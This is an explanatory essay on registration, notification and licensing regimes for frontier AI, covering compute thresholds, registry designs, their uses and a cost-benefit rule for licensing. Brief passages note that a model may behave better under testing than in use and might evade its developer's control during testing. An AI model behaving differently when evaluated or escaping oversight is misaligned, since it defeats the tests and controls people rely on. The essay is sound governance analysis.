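# Registration and notification regimes for frontier AI as alternatives to licensing

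## What registration, notification and licensing each require

Registration and notification regimes for frontier AI are laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to give a government specified information about those models or their development. Their purpose is to let the government know who is developing which models, and with what resources, capabilities and safeguards. The developer must file this information but does not need approval to proceed. Under licensing, the main alternative, a developer may not proceed until an authority approves. Governments have long used both approaches in other fields, from company law to medicines.

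### Frontier models and the number 10^26

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. During training, a computer processes a huge body of text, code or images and adjusts the parameters little by little to make the model better at its task. A training run is one complete training process, which can take several months for a leading model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run.

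Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate these quantities in *Training Compute Thresholds* with the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. To reach 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), a developer would need roughly 530,000 of these chips for a week, or 53,000 for ten weeks. In practice it would need more, since chips seldom run at their rated speed.

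The number is a total and not a speed, a point on which the abbreviations invite mistakes. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) separates FLOPs, the operations performed over a whole training run, from FLOPS, the operations a machine performs each second. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an otherwise careful law review article, use the per-second unit for training thresholds. The slip would matter in a statute. The US executive order of October 2023 used both units for different things, as the research group Convergence Analysis recorded in a 2024 review: 10^26 operations in total for a model, and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. One threshold picks out models and the other picks out machines. (A cluster right at the second figure could complete a 10^26 run in about twelve days.)

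A frontier model here means a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) limits the term to highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too imprecise for regulation, because nobody can reliably tell before training which capabilities a model will have. Legislators have mostly defined frontier models by training compute instead. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's frontier AI statute of September 2025 covers models that have broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of uses, and that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Later fine-tuning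 counts toward that total.

Compute is a practical legal test because a developer can estimate it before the run begins and an outside party such as a cloud provider can verify it. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of 10^26 operations at close to $100 million or more, at 2023 prices, and a company that can pay that much can presumably afford the paperwork. Compute is a much less reliable measure of danger. Heim and Koessler themselves call it an imperfect proxy for risk, and better algorithms let developers get more capability out of the same number of operations each year. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the 10^26 figure arbitrary and points out that smaller models can also set the frontier. The criticism has some merit, since Anderljung and colleagues offered the figure only as an example when they suggested it, three months before the executive order adopted it.

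Heim and Koessler respond that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to find models worth a closer look, and that safeguards should then be chosen using better evidence. This defence seems stronger for a filing duty than for a license. If the threshold catches a harmless model, a filing duty means some unnecessary paperwork for the developer, while a license requirement could delay a product.

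The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but only a fifth of the American one. It estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26, well above both. Epoch AI also finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it increases tenfold in under a year and a half, so a fixed threshold will fairly soon cover models that are no longer at the frontier.

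### Four forms of duty

Registration is the lightest duty. It requires filing set information with an authority that records it and cannot refuse it on the merits. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes its core as a requirement to be known to a government agency in order to take part legally in some activity. According to Guha and colleagues, the filer usually submits documents, often with a fee, and updates them at fixed intervals or after a material change, and anyone who fails to file risks a fine or a heavier penalty. Their example is the US law on foreign agents, under which a person who agrees to act for a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days and may not do the work unregistered.

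Even with that last condition, registration differs from permission because the registrant controls the outcome. A foreign agent who files complete and truthful papers has met the law's requirements, and no official then decides whether the agent's work is a good idea.

Notification means telling an authority about a particular event, such as the start of a training run or a public release, before or after it happens. The 2023 executive order, for example, called for reports on training that was under way or planned. Registration instead creates a standing entry that the developer keeps current. Many regimes would sensibly combine the two, with one registration for each developer and a notification for each new model. A developer comes under either duty when it meets a trigger, which may be a compute threshold, a planned release or a level of revenue. California's law, according to Future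 of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, uses compute to identify frontier developers and annual revenue above $500 million to identify the large ones.

Notify-and-wait adds a fixed waiting period, called the objection window. The developer may begin the activity when the window closes, unless the authority has objected. The developer still needs no approval, but the authority can intervene before the activity starts.

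When an activity requires a license, it is unlawful without the authority's permission, which the authority may refuse. Guha and colleagues find that licensing typically involves substantial review and deliberation before the authority decides, usually against some minimum standard. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a demanding version for AI, called "approval regulation", modeled mainly on aircraft certification. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would need the regulator's authorization to begin. The developer would then have to agree with the regulator on a list of requirements and a set of experiments, and could deploy the model only after the experiments showed that the model met the requirements.

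Any of these duties can apply at different stages of a model's life, and the stage affects what the duty covers. Anderljung and colleagues observe that companies often use a model internally, or test it with paid crowdworkers, before they release it widely. Someone could also steal the model during that period. A duty that begins only at public release misses all of a developer's internal use of a model, including use before any release.

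The ranking of registration as less strict than notification is only approximate, because a register that demands hundreds of pages may burden a developer more than a one-page notice. Strictness increases more when the regulator can object, and again when the developer needs the regulator's approval.

### Two questions that classify a regime

Two questions are enough to classify any regime, whatever its statute calls it. The first is whether the activity may begin if the authority does not respond. The second is whether the authority may refuse on the merits, meaning because it judges the activity unsafe or undesirable, and not only because the form is incomplete or the fee is unpaid.

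| Form of duty | May the activity begin if the authority says nothing? | May the authority refuse on the merits? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Yes, once the developer has filed | No |
| Notification | Yes | No |
| Notify-and-wait | Yes, when the objection window closes | Yes, by objecting within the window |
| License | No | Yes |

Company formation, large mergers and new medicines are familiar examples of registration, notification and licensing, respectively. A registrar of companies must enter a new company whose papers are in order, whatever the registrar thinks of its business plan. Two large companies that intend to merge must notify the competition authority and wait a set period, after which they may complete the deal unless the authority has acted against it. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it, however long that takes.

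The effect of a slow or understaffed office depends on whether its silence counts as permission. Suppose an AI authority has five technical staff and forty filings to review. Under notify-and-wait, the models it has no time to examine go ahead, while under licensing they are held back whether or not they are safe. Much of the dispute over licensing is between people who worry mostly about missed dangers, and would rather hold back some safe models, and people who worry mostly about stalled research, and would rather let some unexamined models proceed.

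Company registration also shows a combination that the table leaves out, in which an office can delay applicants but has no power to reject them. In many countries a company does not exist until the registrar issues a certificate, so the founders have to wait if the registrar does not respond. An AI register could delay models in the same way if developers had to wait for a registration number before releasing them. Drafters who want only registration can avoid this by treating the duty as complete on the day the developer submits the form.

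### Misleading names

The word "registration" in a statute is weak evidence of what the statute requires. Guha and colleagues note that regulators do not clearly separate registration from licensing, and that many registration regimes require government approval. In their example, a manufacturer "registers" a pesticide with the US Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency first weighs the costs and benefits of the pesticide's use and may refuse. By the two questions, this is a license. Medical devices are a mixed case because every manufacturer registers with the Food and Drug Administration and lists its devices, but some higher-risk devices also need approval before sale.

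The same confusion appears in writing about AI. Hadfield lists pesticides beside cars and securities as instances of registration, and uses both "registration" and "licensing" for China's rules on AI models. Convergence Analysis defines a model registry as a government database to which developers submit models before release, but then gives drug regulation as a precedent, including its mandatory clinical trials. *AI Model Registries* (2024) counts the United States, the European Union and China as having all begun mandatory AI registration, but notes that their systems serve different ends, so a legislator learns very little from hearing that other countries already have registries. China's system was concerned with public opinion and social disruption. In the EU, the database that Convergence Analysis describes covered AI systems in high-risk uses and resembled a contact directory. The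 American reports concerned models with very large training runs.

A registration regime can also give the government power to stop an activity after registration. Hadfield's proposed registry would impose no safety standard at entry, but commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered before using it. If a serious risk came to light, the government could therefore quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch". Anderljung and colleagues note a similar power in securities law, where public trading in a company's stock effectively ends when the US Securities and Exchange Commission revokes its registration. Because an authority that cannot refuse registration on the merits can still remove a registrant later, the question about refusal should cover staying on the register as well as getting onto it.

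A de facto license is a voluntary or informational duty that developers cannot in practice bypass. Guha and colleagues point out that a disclosure duty with extraordinary compliance costs operates as a licensing scheme or even a ban, because few developers can meet it. A duty can also be voluntary on paper while no developer dares to go ahead without satisfying it. Reading the statute will not always reveal a de facto license.

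### Origins in 2023

Registration and licensing entered the debate on frontier AI almost together. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed licensing in testimony to the US Senate. That July, Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind named three building blocks for regulation: safety standards, registration and reporting to give regulators visibility, and mechanisms to make developers comply, possibly including licenses. They wrote that governments could start work on standards and visibility immediately, but that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. For the models of the day, they thought licensing could be an excessive burden. Also in July, Hadfield, one of the co-authors,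 and two other colleagues proposed a national registry. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of sophisticated general-purpose models both to register with an oversight body and to obtain a license from it. Of these measures, the executive order that President Biden signed in October adopted only reporting.

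## What a government gains from knowing who is building what

A register of frontier models is worth having only if officials would act differently because of what it contains. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) is the best-known early argument that they would. The short proposal was written by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Tim O'Reilly, who runs a technology publishing company. They complained that officials knew only what AI companies had chosen to tell them, and that even the companies could only guess what their rivals were building.

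### The 2023 proposal

Each country would set up a register of large generative models. In the United States, a secure office inside the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run it at first. Developers would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model or the data files. The threshold for registration would combine size and capability, and would be set near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.

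The office would keep the filings confidential to protect trade secrets, whereas the draft EU law of the time would have put details of such models in a public database. At least initially, the proposal would require developers only to file honestly and adequately, with no compulsory tests or safety standards. Deceptive or inadequate filings would lead to penalties, including removal from the register, and it would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model.

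Hadfield and colleagues expected a register to show officials who was responsible for each model, help them enforce export controls and the laws against biological weapons, and build their expertise for later policy. They also expected registration to separate scrupulous developers from the rest, because anyone who dodged such an easy requirement would deserve a closer look from law enforcement. This last benefit is limited because a register lists only the developers that file. To find the others, officials need a second source, such as a chip seller's records or a tip from a customer.

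There is also a democratic argument for the proposal. Executives who answer to shareholders should not alone decide how fast such a technology spreads or what tests it needs, so it is not legitimate for them alone to know what the models can do. This seems right, but a confidential register informs civil servants but not voters, so it only partly addresses the concern.

### From public data to confidential reports

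In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic hoped that governments could learn most of what they needed without requiring developers to file anything. They wanted governments to continuously test AI products on the market, count research papers by topic, track scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and watch where developers were using large amounts of compute. Governments would examine what any customer could buy, without privileged access to company secrets, although the plan allowed confidential exchanges about security threats. Without such monitoring, they predicted, new products would keep surprising officials and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

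The plan depended on companies continuing to publish. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its compute or design. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023), Mulani and Whittlestone cited that decision as a sign that public information was becoming scarcer. They proposed a voluntary pilot in which companies would report confidentially to the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence. A "training run report" would cover the model's compute and capability test results. Companies would ideally submit a first version at least a month before training began, and a fuller one at least a month before deployment. A policy manager and two technical experts would read the reports and send recommendations to standards bodies, regulators and national security advisers.

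Mulani and Whittlestone argued that the UK government still needed reports, even though three companies had just promised it early access to their models. Reports could include results from tests that the government lacked the skill to run, and facts that nobody can discover by using a model, such as where the chips were. They could also arrive before a model was finished.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing some information beyond government. Developers would report their training and deployment plans only to government, but their reports on dangerous capabilities, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers who reported too. A company that learned of a dangerous capability in a rival's model could then look for it in its own. A register that only officials can read doesn't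 provide this benefit, so a drafter who wants it will need a separate channel for sharing reports with the commercial details removed.

### Four aims and a change of rationale

*AI Model Registries*, which Hadfield wrote in 2024 with Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng, worked the 2023 sketch up into a full design, complete with a list of fields. It gives a registry four aims:

- monitoring, which includes forecasting future models and coordinating with other governments in an emergency;
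- enforcement, because officials can find the models to which a rule applies and contact the people responsible;
- a basis for new rules, which legislators could fit to the capabilities that developers actually report;
- public expertise, since the staff who run the registry would learn to interpret test results and could advise other agencies.

The third aim is the contentious one. The report denies that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and it advises against licensing for now because safety tests and standards are too immature to enforce with confidence. But it also lists nine measures that a registry could support, including licensing, limits on access to the most powerful models and compulsory off-switches, and a developer could reasonably read that list as a plan.

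In a February 2026 paper, Hadfield keeps most of the design but changes the reason for it. The central idea is now "legibility", the political scientist James Scott's term for a state's ability to see the people and things it governs. Early states imposed surnames and drew land maps to collect taxes. A regulator can buy a car, crash it and use public science to interpret the result. Frontier models are illegible in an unusual way, because their developers keep training methods secret and cannot themselves fully explain how the models behave.

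The threshold should therefore be set where the government's knowledge ends rather than where danger begins. This has a political advantage, because a legislature can set up a register without deciding whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think it could, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, finds the idea ridiculous. Hadfield also asks developers to report the tests they have run and the risks they know of.

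The paper also proposes a second register, for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It is meant to let anyone whom an agent harms or cheats find a person or company to sue, so its entries would have to be public. An AI Frontiers article that followed an August 2026 workshop Hadfield co-hosted takes up the same proposal.

Hadfield contributed to both registry proposals and to the paper by Kolt and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent papers would be. Another drawback is that legibility as a rationale could justify collecting almost any information, since there is always more to know.

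### The decision test

Whittlestone and Clark thought a monitoring scheme was most likely to fail if the government funded a measurement body that had no connection to the right departments and whose findings didn't inform any actual decision. They advised starting with small pilots, each serving a known policy need and a named group of officials. *AI Model Registries* similarly proposes dropping any field from the registration form that has no clear link to the registry's goals.

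A drafter can apply this advice by asking, for every claimed benefit, which decision an official would make differently with the information, and by when. "Better situational awareness" fails this test because it doesn't specify a decision. Four of the benefits that advocates claim do specify one, or can be restated so that they do.

| Use of the register | Decision that might change | When the official needs the information |
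|---|---|---|
| Emergency contact | Whom to call, and which model to ask them to suspend | Within hours |
| Export controls | Whether to investigate or stop a transfer | Before the chips or the model leave the country |
| Forecasting | When to start preparing defenses, tests or rules | Months before release |
| Resetting a threshold | Whether to raise, lower or replace it | By the next scheduled review |

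A register can give the government an emergency contact at each developer. If a security agency learns on a Saturday night that criminals are using a model to attack hospitals, the duty officer needs the direct number of someone who can suspend the service. Supplying that number takes a developer a few minutes a year, and no other entry in a register so clearly justifies the effort. Officials presumably have such numbers for the largest companies already, so most of the gain would come from newer and foreign developers. The entry should name an engineer or executive with authority over the model, because the agent listed in company registers to receive legal papers often can't shut it down.

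A contact list lets officials reach a developer in an emergency, but they still have to find out that there is one. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) describes a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, which OpenAI did not report to European regulators. Uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason. A contact list is therefore most useful alongside a clear duty to report incidents.

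Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, including advanced chips and sometimes AI models. To stop a transfer, an official needs to know where the chips are, who operates them and who holds copies of the model. The 2023 proposal was meant to help with export controls, but none of its four items covers any of this. A model's size and capabilities might help an official judge whether a control applies to it, but not where it is going. The UK proposal comes closer because it asks about the type, number and location of the chips and the company that provides them.

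Smugglers are unlikely to file, so officials would have to compare the register with other records to find them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends reports of hardware stockpiles, which would help with that comparison. Filings may be more useful for revising export controls than for catching violators. Guha and colleagues recount that Nvidia responded to American limits by designing slower chips that fell just under the performance threshold. If filings showed developers training frontier models on such chips, officials would have a reason to tighten the limit.

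Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's general performance and its size, data and training compute. Knowing about a planned training run therefore gives a government some indication of how well the model will perform. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and, eight months later, reports a plan to use 5 × 10^27 for the next one. At the pace Epoch AI estimates, a tenfold increase should take about 17 months. A cybersecurity agency that saw the report might bring forward its work on protecting hospitals and power grids, and if training took several months, the agency would have that long to prepare.

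To make useful forecasts, a government needs to be notified before training, as in the UK proposal. *AI Model Registries* requires a filing only before public deployment, and Hadfield's 2026 version covers developers that seek to deploy a model, by which stage a forecast is of little use.

Compute is also an incomplete guide. *The Closing Window* warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that work on how AI might cause a catastrophe is still at an early stage, so an official may correctly predict a stronger model without knowing what danger to prepare for. A government that relied on compute filings alone could also miss how companies use AI internally, which could matter most to its forecast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that companies will first use the systems that speed up AI research internally, and that much of the evidence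 will exist only inside those companies. Existing reporting laws either cover such use poorly or do not specify which indicators to report. There is no agreed list of indicators yet, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that earlier proposals leave the specific contents of disclosures unclear.

**Resetting a threshold** is the least urgent use of a register, since officials can wait for an annual review. If most registered models turn out to be harmless, that is a reason to raise the threshold. But a register contains only models above the threshold, so it provides no evidence about dangerous ones below it. Such models may well appear as algorithms improve, and Guha and colleagues point out that fine-tuning or added software tools can also make a model more capable after release. To find out whether the threshold is too high, officials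 would have to test a sample of unregistered models, and for this the public monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021 still looks like the better instrument.

Both registry proposals would initially make the problem worse because they set the threshold just above existing models. This spares developers from filing retrospectively, but it leaves the register empty on its first day, with nothing to compare the first entries against. A few voluntary filings for older models would provide a baseline with little effort.

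### Objections

A filing requirement can give a government information that it can't reliably get from public sources, even though many developers already publish system cards (documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards) and Epoch AI estimates training compute without any legal power to demand the figures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns the transfer of work from staff to AI systems, says that companies disclose this information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics. This makes it hard for an official to compare two companies or notice when one quietly stops publishing a figure. System cards also usually appear at release, which is too late for forecasting, and they are unsuitable for security details or a duty officer's phone number. The existing disclosures are a stronger argument against making developers write everything out again,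 so regulators could accept a copy of a system card wherever it contains the required information.

A more serious worry is that officials will learn of a danger and be unable or unwilling to act. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of the sampled clinical trials violated federal reporting requirements. Officials avoided imposing the daily penalties allowed by law, which could run to thousands of dollars. Hadfield and colleagues reply that existing laws already prohibit many of the worst uses of AI, so officials often have the power to act and lack only the facts. A government can also respond by protecting its own networks or stockpiling medical supplies, which requires no authority over developers.

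These replies hold for three of the four uses, and for emergency contact if the developer cooperates. They do not help with a model that is dangerous but lawful. Kolt and colleagues suggest that national security experts who received a worrying report could propose further tests, but the developer could decline. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that poor visibility could hamper emergency orders, a concern that assumes someone has the power to issue them. A legislature that wants officials to have the power to stop a dangerous but lawful model must grant it separately.

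Officials may also lack the skill to understand what they receive. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical expertise in government, warns that gaps in tools and talent can make AI rules such as mandatory registration counterproductive. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* notes that many of the practical obstacles to licensing also apply to registration. According to Guha and colleagues, even listing the US government's own uses of AI took some thirty Stanford students more than a year, and when the government tried, at most half of the agencies with known uses published an inventory.

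A frontier register should be easier, since agencies disagreed about what counted as AI, whereas a compute threshold is a number that few companies cross. Some uses take little skill, such as calling a telephone number, but judging the quality of a test for biological risk takes a specialist. Hadfield expects the registry to build expertise over time and calls it a "seed crystal" for future agencies. That is plausible only if it hires people who can understand the first filings. The three-person team in the UK proposal seems a reasonable minimum for a handful of developers. Kolt and colleagues would send cybersecurity and biological information straight to the agencies that already have specialists in those fields.

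Finally, a filing duty might leave everyone knowing less, because a developer that must report every alarming test result has a reason to run fewer tests. Kolt and colleagues and Mulani and Whittlestone both recognize this problem, and suggest limiting how officials may use the information or protecting companies from legal liability for what they report. If that protection covered the harm as well as the report, a company could file a warning about its model, release the model anyway and be safer from lawsuits than before. A narrower rule would stop officials from penalizing a developer just because a test went badly, but still let people later injured by the model sue.

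## When registration is enough and when a license is needed

Unlike registration, licensing lets officials stop a developer from training or releasing a model. They can use this power well only if they can tell beforehand which models are dangerous, and the case for registration rests mostly on doubt that they can. The power matters most when the damage would be irreparable, and fear of such damage is the main argument for licensing.

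### The case for registration

A licensing office has to tell developers what they must prove. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) consider whether an office could do this for frontier models, using the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their standard. The FDA approves medicines based on trials that it requires. In drug regulation, the product is a molecule that everyone can identify, the regulator can observe the trials, and doctors already know most of the ways a drug can injure a patient. Liver damage, for instance, has been studied for decades, and there are established ways to measure it.

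Frontier models fit this pattern badly. Fine-tuning may change what a model can do, which makes it hard to say exactly what the office approved. A model may also cause harms that nobody has imagined, and it may behave better in a test than in use. Carpenter and Ezell add that better policy or industry changes could close these gaps, so they do not regard approval as impossible.

Guha and colleagues point out that pre-sale tests work best when they imitate ordinary use. Car crash tests copy common road accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single ordinary use to copy. Developers also update their models often, and a licensing office would have to decide which updates need a new license. The FDA has explored approving some future updates to medical AI in advance, though not updates that extend it to a new setting or a new group of patients. This approach would be hard to adapt to a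 model that people use for almost anything.

These criticisms date from 2024, but the main one still held in early 2026. Hadfield wrote that year that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior from a model, was largely ad hoc. Governments had been unable to specify how developers should do it or what result would be acceptable.

Some kinds of oversight are possible while standards are still immature. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and adding detailed rules over time. It assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing precise instructions. That may well be true of supervision, where an official can ask for improvements month after month. But a licensing official has to grant or refuse the license, and could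 justify either decision if the only standard were "safe and secure".

Licensing also costs more and takes longer. According to Stanford HAI, a scheme would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria, which would take months or even years to establish. Each licensing decision would then take more time. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review time was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to 10.1 months for standard drug applications, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time partly by relying on less evidence. Even ten months is long in AI, because the compute used to train leading models nearly quadruples in that time at the growth rate Epoch AI estimates.

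*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against pre-approval, argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. This probably overstates the loss, since customers could keep using the previous model. But the delay would also hold back defensive uses, such as finding security flaws in software. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments done before the regulator decides. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly might therefore spend much less on approval than the drug industry's experience suggests, if the regulator accepted those tests.

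Established companies can absorb the costs of licensing more easily than new ones. Guha and colleagues cite a study of new high-risk medical devices, which found that they faced meaningful competition only from incumbents. They cite another that linked lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state would license health care occupations. The effect in frontier AI is harder to predict. A company that can spend $100 million on a training run can also afford lawyers, so a license might add little difficulty for it. The companies most at risk would be those just reaching the threshold. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may depend partly on an industry having only a few large companies, because a regulator can monitor those. If so, a license that shut out newcomers would make the regulator's job easier, and officials would have little reason to prevent that.

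A license means that an authority has examined a model and found it safe enough. Customers may therefore take fewer precautions than they would have without the license, even if the tests were poor. As an example, Carpenter and Ezell note that the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An entry in a register implies much less, although people may still read too much into it. Guha and colleagues warn that incomplete disclosures can give false assurance, and mention that US Customs and Border Protection at first left a heavily used facial-recognition system out of its published list of AI uses. A registration statute could reduce this risk by forbidding developers to advertise registration as approval.

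Officials with the power to refuse a model may use it for bad reasons. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, predicts that a licensing agency would punish politically disfavored companies. Yet Londoño considers the American arrangement of mid-2026 worse than a formal license. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and, as a Hoover Institution paper notes, explicitly said that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The government then used export controls against Anthropic's newest models without any public standard for what would make a model safe, and the company had to negotiate privately to have the controls lifted. Londoño argues that a licensing law passed by Congress would have required officials to publish their reasons and allow appeals. A register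 therefore protects developers from arbitrary decisions only if the government has no other power it can easily use against them.

A register should also be easier to repeal than a licensing regime, which is useful if the legislature has misjudged the danger. Anderljung and colleagues warn that premature regulation could become hard to change. Companies that have paid for licenses have a reason to keep the requirement for their rivals, and a licensing agency has staff and perhaps fee income to defend. Few people would fight as hard to keep a filing duty, although some opponents fear that a register would grow into a licensing regime.

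### What a register cannot stop

Registration alone does not stop a dangerous product from being sold. *Certified Safe* opens with a case from 1937, when an American company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide after checking only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, but nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors had reported deaths. It had killed more than 100 people by the time inspectors recovered the remaining stock. With a register, the inspectors would have known whom to call, but a toxicity test before sale would have kept the medicine off the market.

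Chemists in 1937 knew how to test for that poison, while nobody has an equally reliable test for a dangerous model. But inspectors could collect the bottles, whereas no authority can recall every copy of a model once its parameters are public. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the parameters only to researchers who applied, but within a week people had posted them on several websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues.

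Registration works better for a model that stays on its developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw it. Hadfield's "off-switch", which would let the government suspend a model's registration, suits this case. Hadfield suggests that a buyer's software might check the registration every time it calls the model. A suspension could then halt ordinary commercial use within hours, but it would not stop a criminal with a stolen copy.

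Theft can also happen before release. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug that never reaches the market poses little risk, whereas someone could steal and use an unreleased model. A model might also evade its developer's control during testing. In both cases a license that covered only deployment would come too late. Anderljung and colleagues therefore consider licensing development as well, on conditions such as security against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. They cite as precedents experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate for testing, and the US program for dangerous pathogens and toxins, under which most people who hold those agents must register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections.

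The approval procedure in *Certified Safe* also begins before training. To get a run authorized, the developer would give the regulator details of the model, a timetable, an estimate of how the model's capabilities would progress, and proof of agreed safety and security measures. The regulator would monitor the training. If the model later passed the agreed experiments, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" setting out the conditions for legal use and the safeguards the developer must maintain.

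The report's main precedent is aircraft certification. As evidence that it has worked, the report cites a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. That count excludes the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 aboard the Boeing 737 MAX, a plane the US Federal Aviation Administration had certified.

*Certified Safe* also lists serious obstacles. Developers might use a model internally without authorization, and regulators would need a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments to test them. The report says that approval can be effective in the future only if better evaluations, agreed conditions for release and better tracking of compute come early. The most detailed licensing proposal is therefore fairly close on timing to *AI Model Registries*, which would delay licensing until the standards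 mature.

Even with imperfect tests, licensing can change how companies behave. Carpenter and Ezell explain that companies test more when the regulator's bar for release is higher than their own. A company with more products on the way also has good reason to keep the regulator's trust. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that fines give a weaker incentive, because rich technology companies often budget for them as a routine expense. But the regulator loses much of its leverage after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

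A registration law can have some of this leverage too. If commercial buyers may use only registered models, as Hadfield proposes, a developer that refuses to file loses most of its market. This gives developers a reason to file completely and honestly, though not necessarily to make the model safer. Some supporters of stricter rules would still value the information. The AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024), a memo on an expert discussion, concludes that documentation requirements alone would be a "step-change" and would give authorities legal grounds for later enforcement.

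Legislators can also make safety measures compulsory without requiring a license. Anderljung and colleagues describe a supervisory authority that could fine developers for breaking mandatory standards and, in the worst cases, deny them access to the market. They think licensing is warranted if such tools look inadequate against a possible large-scale harm. Their doubts about licensing the models of 2023 are weak evidence about whether to license those of late 2026.

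### A decision rule

A simple formula expresses this test in numbers. A license is worth its extra cost when

*p* × *L* × (*a* − *b*) > *C*

- *p* is the chance that frontier models will cause serious harm in a given year if neither regime prevents it.
- *L* is the loss if that harm happens, in dollars, including a value for lives.
- *a* is the chance that licensing would prevent the harm.
- *b* is the chance that registration would prevent it, because officials act on what they learn.
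- *C* is the yearly cost of licensing over and above registration, including delay, weaker competition and abuse by officials.

Under registration, the expected yearly loss is *p* × *L* × (1 − *b*), because a loss occurs only if the harm arises and registration fails to prevent it. Under licensing, it is *p* × *L* × (1 − *a*). Licensing therefore lowers the expected yearly loss by *p* × *L* × (*a* − *b*) compared with registration.

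The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works. The opponent and the supporter of licensing agree on the size of the loss and the cost of a license.

| | Opponent of licensing | Supporter of licensing |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of serious harm in a year | 0.5% | 2% |
| *L*, loss | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| *a*, chance that licensing prevents it | 30% | 60% |
| *b*, chance that registration prevents it | 20% | 20% |
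| Yearly saving from licensing | $0.5 billion | $8 billion |
| *C*, added yearly cost | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Is a license worth it? | No | Yes |

The supporter's estimate of the saving is 16 times the opponent's, because the supporter thinks the harm is four times as likely and the advantage of licensing over registration is four times as large. If the opponent accepted only the supporter's view of the danger, or only the supporter's view of how well licensing works, the opponent's estimate would rise to $2 billion. That is still less than the cost, so the opponent would still reject licensing. With these numbers, agreement about the danger alone would not settle the dispute, but a cheaper license might. If the added cost were $1.5 billion, either change would be enough to persuade the opponent.

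Legislators have more influence over the gap between *a* and *b* than over *p* and *L*, which take up much of the public argument. The gap is small when the developer hosts the model, the harm would build up slowly and officials have the power to suspend the model. An objection window would narrow it further by letting officials stop a model before release. The gap is wide when the harm would be sudden or permanent, but only if officials have a test that can detect the danger in advance.

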